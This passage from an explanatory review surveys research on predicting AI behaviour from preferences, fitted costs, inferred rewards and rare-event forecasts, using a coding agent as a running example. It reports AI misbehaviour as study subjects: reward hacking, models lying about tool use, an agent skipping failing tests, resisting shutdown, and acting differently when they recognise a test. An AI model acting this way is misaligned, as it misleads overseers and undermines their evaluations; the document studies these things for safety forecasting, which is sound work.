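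Suppose that our coding agent, when asked to choose between outcomes, strongly prefers software without hidden faults to software that is finished on time. Its developers could test this preference at increasing distances:

1. A user asks whether to postpone a release to look for faults.
2. The agent can choose to work on a hard repair or a quick improvement.
3. The agent is behind schedule and can skip a failing test.
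4. The agent has to make a repair, and the developers measure how carefully it does so.

The preference would probably predict the agent's advice in the first case, but the studies give little reason to expect it to predict how much care the agent takes in the fourth. The developers most want to know about the third case, where the agent has to make a decision but nobody asks which outcome it prefers. Neither study's main experiments include a case like that.

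An experiment of this kind would also isolate the effect of a task's distance from the preference question. Donation advice and essays differ in that distance and in whether they test the model's judgment or its effort. The results also come in different units (a rank correlation of 0.98, an accuracy of 94% and a win rate of 51%), so nobody can fit a precise curve to them.

### Was there room for an effect?

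One objection to Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is that the models may already have been writing as well as they could. Models do seem to perform as well as they can on standard tests without being urged to. Ackerman reports that telling them to do their best did not improve their scores in mathematics, science or programming, which is why the study used writing tasks. This could also help explain why preferences had so little effect on BoolQ.

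Limited ability does not explain the result for writing. In the effort experiment, asking the models for effort produced texts that were easily better than those from the ordinary prompt. Zhou and Ackerman compared these ordinary-prompt texts with texts written for highly preferred outcomes. The texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the comparisons, so the models could have written better but did not.

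Another possibility is that the outcomes were not attractive enough. In that case, the preferred version should have won more often when the difference in utility was larger, but Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend. The preferred version did win 57% of comparisons in the tenth of the sample with the largest differences. Ackerman attributes this exception to political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low rather than better for those they ranked high.

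Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that a strong aversion may carry over when a strong attraction does not. The harmful outcomes included funding for research on biological weapons, and the models wrote worse for them even after the researchers removed outright refusals. But developers train models to avoid helping with such things, and that caution may affect the writing without involving a general ranking of outcomes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test outcomes that a model ranks very low but that developers have not trained it to avoid.

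### Would a model believe the offer?

A model may recognize that no real sponsor would save 60 pandas because of an essay about parking. The prompt also told the models to focus only on the essay topic, which they might have taken to mean that they should ignore the prize.

Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. He adds that when models wrote out their reasoning, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to accept the offer. The first reply is weaker, because a model could react to a mention of biological weapons without believing that the competition is real, just as it might refuse to describe such weapons in a story. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays did not make the preferred outcomes any more effective, so the problem was probably not a lack of time to consider the offer.

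A more realistic test would give the model consequences it can observe. For example, an agent could manage a small budget for two projects over several weeks and see the progress of each. This would be more expensive than using a sentence about a sponsor, and harder to control for other differences.

### Preferences may guide choices but not effort

Even a model that believed the offer might not work harder for outcomes it prefers. A conscientious translator may hope that one client succeeds and another fails, yet translate equally well for both. Her preferences would still show if she could choose her clients. Developers train language models to be helpful to everyone, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh a model's preferences once it has a task.

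Ackerman argues that preferring one thing to another normally means working harder for it, and that the measured preferences are therefore unlike human desires. He also concludes that apparently misaligned preferences are probably not a safety concern, but this goes too far. A model that consistently recommends one charity over another to thousands of users can redirect a lot of money, even if the preference doesn't improve its essays. Recommendations are also the behavior that the rankings predict best. In their paper, Zhou and Ackerman conclude more cautiously that coherent choices alone are not evidence of an effect on behavior in other contexts.

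*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were stable, correlating at 0.88 between two rounds of the same question. The models rated tasks such as explaining code higher than repetitive ones such as counting to a billion.

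In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks, expecting to carry out the one they picked. The researchers recorded the choice and stopped the model before it began the work. All five models tended to choose the task for which they had reported more motivation. For the model with the weakest relationship between reported motivation and choice, a 50-point difference in reported motivation corresponds to choosing the higher-rated task about 69% of the time.

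In a separate test of performance, Nahum and colleagues gave each model one task at a time and had another language model grade the result. The motivation a model reported beforehand correlated with its grade at 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in grades. That is more than Zhou and Ackerman's results would suggest, but Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed what would happen if the model won, while Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. Some of those tasks were physical or illegal, so a model may have reported low motivation because it expected to fail or refuse. Ackerman similarly suggests in reply that a report of motivation is arguably a prediction of how well the model will do. Such a prediction can be useful to a forecaster, but it does not show that liking a task makes the model try harder.

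Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence meant to change the model's motivation. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference and that there was "no point in trying hard" reliably lowered the quality of its work. That sentence comes close to an instruction to do less, the reverse of Zhou and Ackerman's request for effort. A promised reward of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but had mixed effects on how well they did it, as one would expect if incentives affect choices more than effort.

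The results for the threat of losing money fit this account less well. In every model except Llama, the threat raised both effort and performance more than the promise of a reward did. An outcome that depends on success can therefore affect a model's work, at least in these older models. Who the outcome affects may matter, since the loss would fall on the model, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes affected people, animals or public policy. Nahum and colleagues did not test whether a model's own ranking of outcomes predicts which threats or rewards will make it work harder.

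Choices between tasks may be the more promising basis for forecasting what agents do, because agents often choose their next task. Wang and colleagues found that models choose shorter tasks when the work is tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it is creative. If this preference carries over, an agent with a long list of tedious repairs should stop early more often than one with an equally long list of more interesting repairs. Developers could test this by giving an agent both kinds of list and counting how many repairs it completes on each.

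## Inferring goals from choices and predicting choices elsewhere

An agent that picks its next repair from a list knows what it will get, but agents often have to act without knowing the outcome. When a test fails, our coding agent may not know whether the software has a fault or the test is badly written. It can skip the test, look for a fault or ask the user. Its decision should depend on how likely it thinks a software fault is and how heavily it weighs each possible mistake. A forecaster who could infer these weights from past decisions could combine them with new probabilities to predict unobserved decisions.

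### Costs inferred from diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer weights of this kind from medical decisions. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort) short descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic.

In one query, the model states the probability p that the patient has the condition. In a separate query, it says whether it can make a decision and which diagnosis it would give. If it says it cannot decide, the researchers count that as a deferral. Asking for p provides information about the model's beliefs, which the observer in Bellot and colleagues' medical example lacked despite knowing the AI's goal. The answers seem reliable enough for this purpose, because adding random noise that shifted the probabilities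 by about 10% changed the typical result by at most 2.5%.

Three numbers then describe the model's goal: the cost F of a false alarm, the cost M of a missed illness, and the cost D of deferring. The expected costs of the three options are

diagnose the condition: F · (1 − p)

rule it out: M · p

defer: D

With F = 1, M = 4 and D = 0.4, the inferred goal amounts to two thresholds on p. Diagnosing has the lowest expected loss when p is above 60%, ruling out has the lowest when p is below 10%, and deferring has the lowest in between.

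The researchers fit the costs with the logit formula, setting each option's utility to the negative of its expected cost. Multiplying all three costs by the same number changes how random the choices are but not the thresholds, so the researchers interpret only the ratios between the costs.

They also asked the models to state the costs, both in general and for particular patients. They then worked out the lowest-cost decision under each set of stated costs and counted how often the model chose it. For the last column, they included the model's own stated probability in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

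| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, minimal effort** | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| **GPT-5, high effort** | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs did better than the stated ones for every model, though only barely for Llama. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked what the costs "should be" rather than asking about the model's own conduct. They also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing, but the decision prompt asked only whether the model could decide. A model might consider unnecessary tests expensive and still say that a few symptoms are not enough for a diagnosis.

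### How far the commonest decision would get

Yamin and colleagues calculate the match rates on the same decisions they used to fit the costs, and they report no test on held-out patients. This probably inflates the match rates only slightly, because fitting three numbers to many decisions leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger problem is that in some settings the models almost always deferred. The fitted cost of deferral is then close to zero, so deferring has the lowest expected cost for nearly every patient, whatever the probability of illness.

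If a model defers for 75% of patients, always predicting deferral matches 75% of its decisions. A 75% match rate for the fitted costs would then be no evidence that they capture how the model weighs mistakes. Yamin and colleagues do not report how often each model deferred or how well this simple forecast would do, so the match rates do not show how much, if at all, the fitted costs improve on predictions from a tally of past decisions.

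The diabetes cases illustrate the problem. With minimal effort, GPT-5's decisions matched its fitted costs 98.6% of the time and its stated costs never. That is what one would see if the model nearly always deferred and its stated costs never favored deferral. Such costs are easy to produce, because deferral is the cheapest option for some patients only if

D < F · M / (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 4, the limit is 0.8, so a model that rated deferral as bad as a false alarm would never defer if it followed its own ratings.

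In four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, however, at least one set of stated costs matched the decisions more often than the fitted costs did. On heart disease, for example, Llama's decisions matched the fitted costs in 49.5% of cases and the costs it stated for each patient in 68.0%. This can happen because the fit maximizes the probability of the observed decisions rather than the number of matches. The fitted costs were therefore not always the best available description of the decisions by the researchers' own measure.

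The results are more convincing when the prompt includes a probability. Match rates rose in that case, even though the models deferred less and always predicting deferral would therefore have been less accurate. Two thresholds seem to describe a model's decisions well once it has a probability to compare with them.

### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. In one experiment they told the model which costs to use, and in another they gave it an accurate probability of illness. They measured the gain from each change as the percentage reduction in the total cost of the model's decisions, so a drop from 200 to 140 is a gain of 30%.

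To forecast the gain from new costs, they simulated a decision maker that used the model's stated probabilities and switched from the fitted costs to the new ones. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual gains, so they accounted for about 31% of the variation in those gains.

The fitted costs contribute little to this success. After the switch, the simulated decisions depend only on the stated probabilities and the new costs. The simulation uses the fitted costs only to reconstruct the decisions before the switch, which the researchers had already recorded. The correlation therefore mainly supports the assumption that a model will roughly follow the costs it receives. But that assumption often fails. When the researchers refitted the costs after the prompt, GPT-5's ratios had moved away from the requested ones in 12.5% of settings with high effort and 25% with minimal effort.

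The experiment with supplied probabilities is a stricter test because the fitted costs determine the simulated decisions after the change. The correlation between forecast and actual gains was −0.26, so larger forecast gains tended slightly to go with smaller actual ones. Including a probability in the prompt also made the models less willing to defer, as if the cost of deferring had risen, so they were not simply applying their old thresholds to better probabilities.

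The correlations rise to 0.91 for new costs and 0.75 for supplied probabilities if the simulation uses costs refitted after the new prompt. This suggests that changes in the costs describe the prompts' effects well. But these simulations are not forecasts, because the refitted costs come from the decisions that a forecaster would be trying to predict.

The coding agent could react the same way. If its developers add a tool that estimates the chance of a real fault, the estimate may change both what the agent believes about the fault and how readily it asks its user for help. Predictions based on costs fitted before the tool was added could then be wrong.

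### Separating goals from errors in games

Agents that act over several rounds can make systematic errors, such as ignoring later rounds, in addition to the noise that the logit formula allows for. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates goals and errors together from games that a language model plays with a partner.

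Their utility function has terms for the player's own earnings X, the partner's earnings Y, the gap between them, and an environmental score E that earns nobody money:

U = [ m · ( (1 − a) · X + a · Y ) − q · |X − Y| + e · E ] / 10

The weights m, q and e measure how much the player cares about earnings, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and q is negative for a player who likes inequality. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. The ratio e/m is the number of tokens that one unit of the environmental score is worth to the player.

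The three games put these concerns in conflict in different ways. In each round, both players receive ten tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but the two players together receive more than one.
- In the collective-risk game, it is also a contribution. If the players contribute too little between them, they risk losing part of what they kept.
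- In the common-pool game, it is the effort a player spends on extracting a shared resource. Each player's effort lowers the return on the other's, and too much extraction destroys the resource.

In a public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 per token and the partner gains 0.9. A player who cares only about the two players' earnings, with weight a on the partner's and 1 − a on their own, should contribute if −0.4 · (1 − a) + 0.9 · a is positive, which is true when a is above about 0.31.

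Five further numbers describe how the player departs from its best choice:

- *Precision* is how strongly the player favors actions with higher value, as in the logit formula.
- *Discounting* reduces the weight of later rounds.
- *Short-sightedness*, ω, is the probability that the player considers only the current round.
- *Repetition* is a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.
- *Lapses* are choices made at random, with probability ε.

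The probability of an action is then

P = (1 − ε) · [ (1 − ω) · P(far-sighted) + ω · P(short-sighted) ] + ε/11

where both probabilities inside the brackets come from logit formulas that include repetition, and 11 is the number of available actions.

A small contribution can reflect selfishness, short-sightedness or an error, and it may not be possible to tell which from the data. Abels and colleagues therefore assume from the start that large errors are improbable, so the fit attributes choices to large errors only when the data support this. They acknowledge that fitting everything together does not guarantee a unique division between goals and errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests.

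### Trade-offs on paper and in play

Abels and colleagues tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) on 500 scenarios for each game. The scenarios varied in length (one to five rounds), payoffs, and the partner's behavior, which followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of abstract choices, including ten that researchers had already used with people. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chooses between tokens for itself and tokens for an environmental organization. They fitted the same utility function to these choices, leaving out the errors that can only occur over several rounds.

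With no instructions about what to value, the models were much less selfish in the abstract choices than in the games. In the abstract choices, a was about 0.5 for all three models, so they weighted the recipient's earnings as much as their own. In every game, a was close to zero, and the environmental weight was also lower. In the public goods example above, a forecaster using the abstract choices would expect the model to contribute, since 0.5 is well above 0.31, but the weights from the games imply that it would keep its tokens.

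Abels and colleagues used the model fitted to the abstract choices to predict how much each player would earn in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three language models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games, so poor planning cannot be the whole explanation.

The two settings differ in more than the number of concerns involved. The model may infer from a disclosed rule that its partner is a program, and it has less reason to be generous to a program than to a recipient who might be a person. The environmental score in the games is an abstract number, while the tokens in the other tasks go to an organization with a stated cause, so one unit of E may not mean the same thing in both. Still, a forecaster faces such differences whenever a measuring task is used to predict behavior in deployment, and here they were enough to make the forecasts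 of selfish behavior consistently too low.

The models did follow explicit instructions about what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings and another that cares only about the environment. One persona has no preferences. Across the other 23, the fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the abstract choices.

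The exact weights were less reliable. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the average fitted weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. In the common-pool game, restraint protects the resource and often raises the player's own earnings too, so some choices fit either goal. The lower weight therefore does not necessarily mean that the models failed to follow the persona.

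### Moving a fitted model to another game

To test transfer, Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and used it, without refitting, to predict choices in another. A tally of past actions is hard to transfer this way because the same number means something different in each game. Choosing 10 is generous in the public goods game and usually greedy in the common-pool game. Forecasters can instead combine a utility function with the new game's rules to predict choices. Andrews and colleagues found that economic theories had this advantage when the lotteries changed.

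The benchmark was a player that had the persona's intended weights and almost always took the best action. The transferred models predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this benchmark in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game, and were modestly less accurate in the rest. They also had a lower log loss in every comparison, but Abels and colleagues point out that the size of this advantage mainly reflects how nearly deterministic the benchmark is.

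The benchmark has a precision of 10,000. For a player that cares only about its own earnings, one token is worth 0.1 units of utility, so an action that earns one token less than the best one has log odds of −1,000. Each time a language model takes such an action, the benchmark's log loss is about 1,000. If this happens in 1% of decisions, the average loss is about 10, far worse than the 2.40 from guessing at random among the 11 actions, even though the benchmark is right 99% of the time.

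Giving the benchmark a 1% chance of choosing at random would reduce its average loss from 10 to about 0.08 without changing its goal or its most probable action. A large improvement in log loss over the original benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the transferred goals are accurate. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem because accuracy depends only on which action gets the highest probability.

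Abels and colleagues made a fairer comparison within a single game. They predicted choices in held-out scenarios using a model that kept the intended weights fixed and fitted only the errors. A model that also fitted the weights predicted better in every game and on all six measures, though the improvement was smaller than it was over the error-free benchmark. The fitted goals therefore capture something that the instructions and a general tendency to make errors do not.

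No such comparison exists for transfer. The methods section mentions simple choice baselines, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports results for any. Two baselines would be especially informative. One is a player with the intended weights whose errors come from the other game. The other is a statistical model that predicts each choice from its effects on both players' earnings and on the environment, without assuming that the player maximizes anything. This model could also use the new game's rules, so it might transfer as well as the utility function does.

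The result is also limited because each language model received the same persona in both games, and the summary of transfer leaves out the models without one. The transfer may partly reflect obedience to the persona instruction. That is relevant to developers who give a model the same system prompt everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that an uninstructed model has stable goals of its own. A simple forecast that uninstructed models maximize their own earnings might work about as well, since their fitted weights were close to earnings maximization in several cases.

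For every language model and by every measure, the collective-risk game predicted choices in the other two games better than those two predicted each other. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it has features of both: contributing immediately lowers the player's payoff, as in the public goods game, but can also prevent a collapse, as in the common-pool game. The common-pool game predicted choices in the public goods game poorly. Developers who can only test a few situations might therefore look for ones where selfish and unselfish goals sometimes lead to the same action and sometimes to different ones.

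### Value rankings and harmful requests

A developer may want to know which of several models is most likely to misbehave, rather than what one model will do next. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, introduced the LitmusValues method for this purpose. They hoped that a model's values could give early warning of risks nobody had tested for.

The method uses 3,000 dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would stop medical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude also labeled each action with the values that support it, drawn from a list of 16. If a model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over care or protection. Each value's Elo score is calculated from its wins and losses across many such choices.

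The rankings inferred from the models' choices in dilemmas differed from what the models said about their values. When asked to choose between named values, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th, but it came first in their dilemma choices. The stated and inferred rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, although Mahajan and colleagues later showed that such correlations depend strongly on which answers the models are allowed to give.

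Within the dilemmas, some values were associated with risky behavior. Actions labeled with care were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception as other actions, while actions labeled with truthfulness were much less likely to involve seeking power or faking agreement with developers. These ratios are of little use as forecasts because Claude assigned both the values and the risks to the same actions, and an action that upholds truthfulness will rarely count as deception.

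The comparison with HarmBench is more informative because it concerns different behavior. HarmBench measures whether models help with harmful requests, such as those involving cybercrime or biological weapons, and higher scores mean less harmful behavior. Chiu and colleagues correlated the Elo scores of each value with the HarmBench scores of 28 models. Six values had correlations that passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

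| Value | Rank correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| **Privacy** | 0.51 |
| **Truthfulness** | 0.43 |
| **Respect** | 0.40 |
| **Care** | −0.48 |
| **Learning** | −0.49 |
| **Sustainability** | −0.55 |

If all 16 values were unrelated to HarmBench, about one would pass the threshold by chance, so six is more than chance would predict. But Chiu and colleagues mention no correction for testing so many values. Only sustainability would still pass under the strictest common correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

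The 28 models also provide less evidence than 28 unrelated ones would, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Three Claude models score between 84 and 98 on HarmBench, five Gemini models between 63 and 80, and two Mixtral models 45 and 52. Any trait that differs between developers' models, including writing style, could therefore correlate with HarmBench scores in this sample.

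A common cause could plausibly explain these correlations. A developer who works hard to prevent harmful answers may also train its models to protect personal data, so those models would score high on both privacy and HarmBench. Caring about sustainability seems unlikely to directly make a model more willing to help with cybercrime, so that correlation may also have a common cause. If it does, training a model to care less about sustainability would not make it safer.

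A correlation without a causal link can still help with forecasting. If we assume bell-curve distributions, a rank correlation of 0.55 means that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with the lower sustainability score is safer about 69% of the time. For respect, the figure is about 64%. Both beat chance, but a buyer might predict safety better by looking at the developer's earlier models or testing the models with a few harmful requests.

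The forecast can be far off for an individual model. Qwen2.5 7B has a higher Elo score for privacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1148 against 1137), but its HarmBench score is 67.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 98.1.

Researchers could test whether the rankings give early warning by fitting a formula to these 28 models and using it unchanged to predict the scores of models released later. They would need to compare its errors with those of a forecast based only on who developed each model. A separate experiment on a single model could test whether training that changes only its ranking of privacy also changes how it responds to harmful requests.

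### Rewards inferred from trained language models

Other researchers try to infer the reward used to train a language model. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which they first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Since the developers have the reward model, researchers can compare the inferred reward with the real one, which they can't do for commuters or taxi drivers.

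In an early example, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They paired non-toxic responses from the trained models with toxic responses from the same models before this training, and fitted a reward to score the non-toxic response in each pair higher. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the response inside the language model.

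The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, both slightly better than the reward the researchers had used in training. This is good for a toxicity filter, but it shows that the inferred rewards were not exact copies of the original. The method also depends on knowing what to look for. Because the researchers chose pairs that differed in toxicity, the fit had to produce a reward that penalizes toxicity, whatever else the training had changed. Finally, these accuracies don't measure how well the inferred rewards predict what the trained models will write.

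*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs by their origin rather than their toxicity. It aims to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores from a flawed reward without doing what its developers want. For example, a model may learn to write long answers because the reward model scores them higher even when they are no better. The method needs only responses from the model before and after training.

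It assumes that training raises the probability of a response in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

P(after) = P(before) · exp(R/β) / Z

Here β is how strongly the developers discouraged changes from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R = β · ln[ P(after) / P(before) ] + β · ln Z

Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of a long answer from 10% to 30% and lowers that of a short answer from 90% to 70%. The reward for the long answer is then higher than the reward for the short one by ln(3) − ln(7/9), or about 1.35. The method can compare only answers to the same prompt, because Z differs between prompts.

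Computing Z would require summing over all possible responses, so Beigi and colleagues avoid it. They show a neural network one response from the trained model and several from the original, all to the same prompt, and train it to pick out the trained model's response. The score it learns to assign serves as the reward. They then split this score into contributions from many features. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward on known examples of hacking and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its average.

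The inferred rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or more, and the suspicious features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision. New models trained on the inferred reward won close to half of their comparisons with the original models. By these measures, the method recovers much of what training rewarded, at least for the three kinds of hacking the researchers studied, which included excessive length and excessive refusals.

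The inferred reward, like the one that reproduces a tally of past actions, is only a logarithm of frequencies. On the prompts that supplied the data, it gives a forecaster no information beyond the tallies taken before and after training. It can predict behavior on other prompts only if the features that explain the change also matter there. If the main feature is length, a forecaster would expect the model to write longer answers to new questions too. This forecast can be right whether or not the model has anything like a goal of writing at length.

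The method also relies on examples of hacking that someone has already found. It may detect the same trick in new responses, but it cannot label a trick as a problem if nobody has noticed it. A developer could test how far the method extends by fitting the reward to answers on medical questions and using it to predict how training changed the model's answers about software. The developer could then compare the error with that of a forecast that assumes only the same average increase in length.

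## Forecasting from samples of a model's actions

The simplest action-based forecast is a count. Suppose that developers run a model 1,000 times and it never does the thing they fear. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. At a rate of 0.3% that chance is about 5%, so the developers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*:

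upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without an event

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. A rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 events in a million uses. Developers would need 3 million trials without an event to lower the limit to one event per million.

Repeating the same few questions does not provide those trials. If the 1,000 runs are 100 questions asked ten times each, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the question, the developers effectively have 100 trials and the limit is 3%.

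### Extrapolating to the worst query

A clean record treats all harmless answers alike, although some queries may have come much closer than others to producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast behavior that has not yet appeared. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, and estimate for each one the probability p that the model's answer shows the behavior. This takes either many answers per query or, for one exact answer, the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive words.
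2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ: ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment with n queries, find the score that only one query in n should exceed: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which is roughly a straight line on this scale.

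Suppose that one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. The line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| **100** (measured) | 0.01% |
| **1,000** (measured) | 0.1% |
| **10,000** (forecast) | 0.6% |
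| **100,000** (forecast) | 2.1% |
| **1,000,000** (forecast) | 5.4% |

A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would most likely have found nothing.

The worst query isn't the only source of risk. The chance that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing a behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

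To test the forecasts, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 queries in the sample and 90,000 in the deployment.

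The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. Many of these misses were on tiny probabilities, and the average error was below 2 percentage points. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Chan suggests that a judge might penalize underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates, but warns that this would tempt forecasters to exaggerate.

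Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries per substance, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This result is more relevant to a developer, since a malicious user doesn't care about the exact wording.

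They also applied the method to choices such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut the model down. The queries were 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and each question had two options. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no sampled prompt had made the bad option the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. These answers are stated preferences, so even a perfect forecast of them would not show how an agent acts.

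The method doesn't explain why a query is dangerous and needs no theory of the model's goals, but the sampled queries and the later ones must come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one large collection at random. But real users who want forbidden instructions change their approach when it fails, and may soon write queries unlike any in the sample.

### Replaying real conversations

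Researchers can get realistic queries by reusing conversations that users have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the frequency of each kind as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same check on the new model's real conversations.

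The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

| Misbehavior | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Help with violent wrongdoing** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
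| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But much of this correlation reflects stable differences between kinds of misbehavior, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist content. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates on the same scale, hardly better than the 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

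Replay did not clearly beat a forecast that nothing would change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average log loss was slightly higher. Replay was more useful when behavior changed. It came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

Replay also predicted the direction of large changes better than a standard safety test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, replay got the direction right for 12 of the 13 large changes in forbidden content, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Replay therefore helps a developer predict what a new model will do differently, although the old rates are mostly sufficient for estimating typical rates.

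Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They improved their method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The replay's estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the replayed rates differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Differences between the old and new conversations mattered less. Without the faults in the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

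That result applies to successive versions of one product, whose users probably ask for similar things from one month to the next. Older conversations from other users still gave a rough idea of the rates. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. If a new model deletes a file that the old model kept, the record doesn't show what happens next, and running an untested model on the live system could cause the harm that developers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.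 Another model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. This is good evidence that the simulation looks real to a language model, but a realistic simulation could still give the wrong rate of misbehavior.

Models may act differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Replay largely avoids obvious signs of a test. A language model asked to spot tests labeled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

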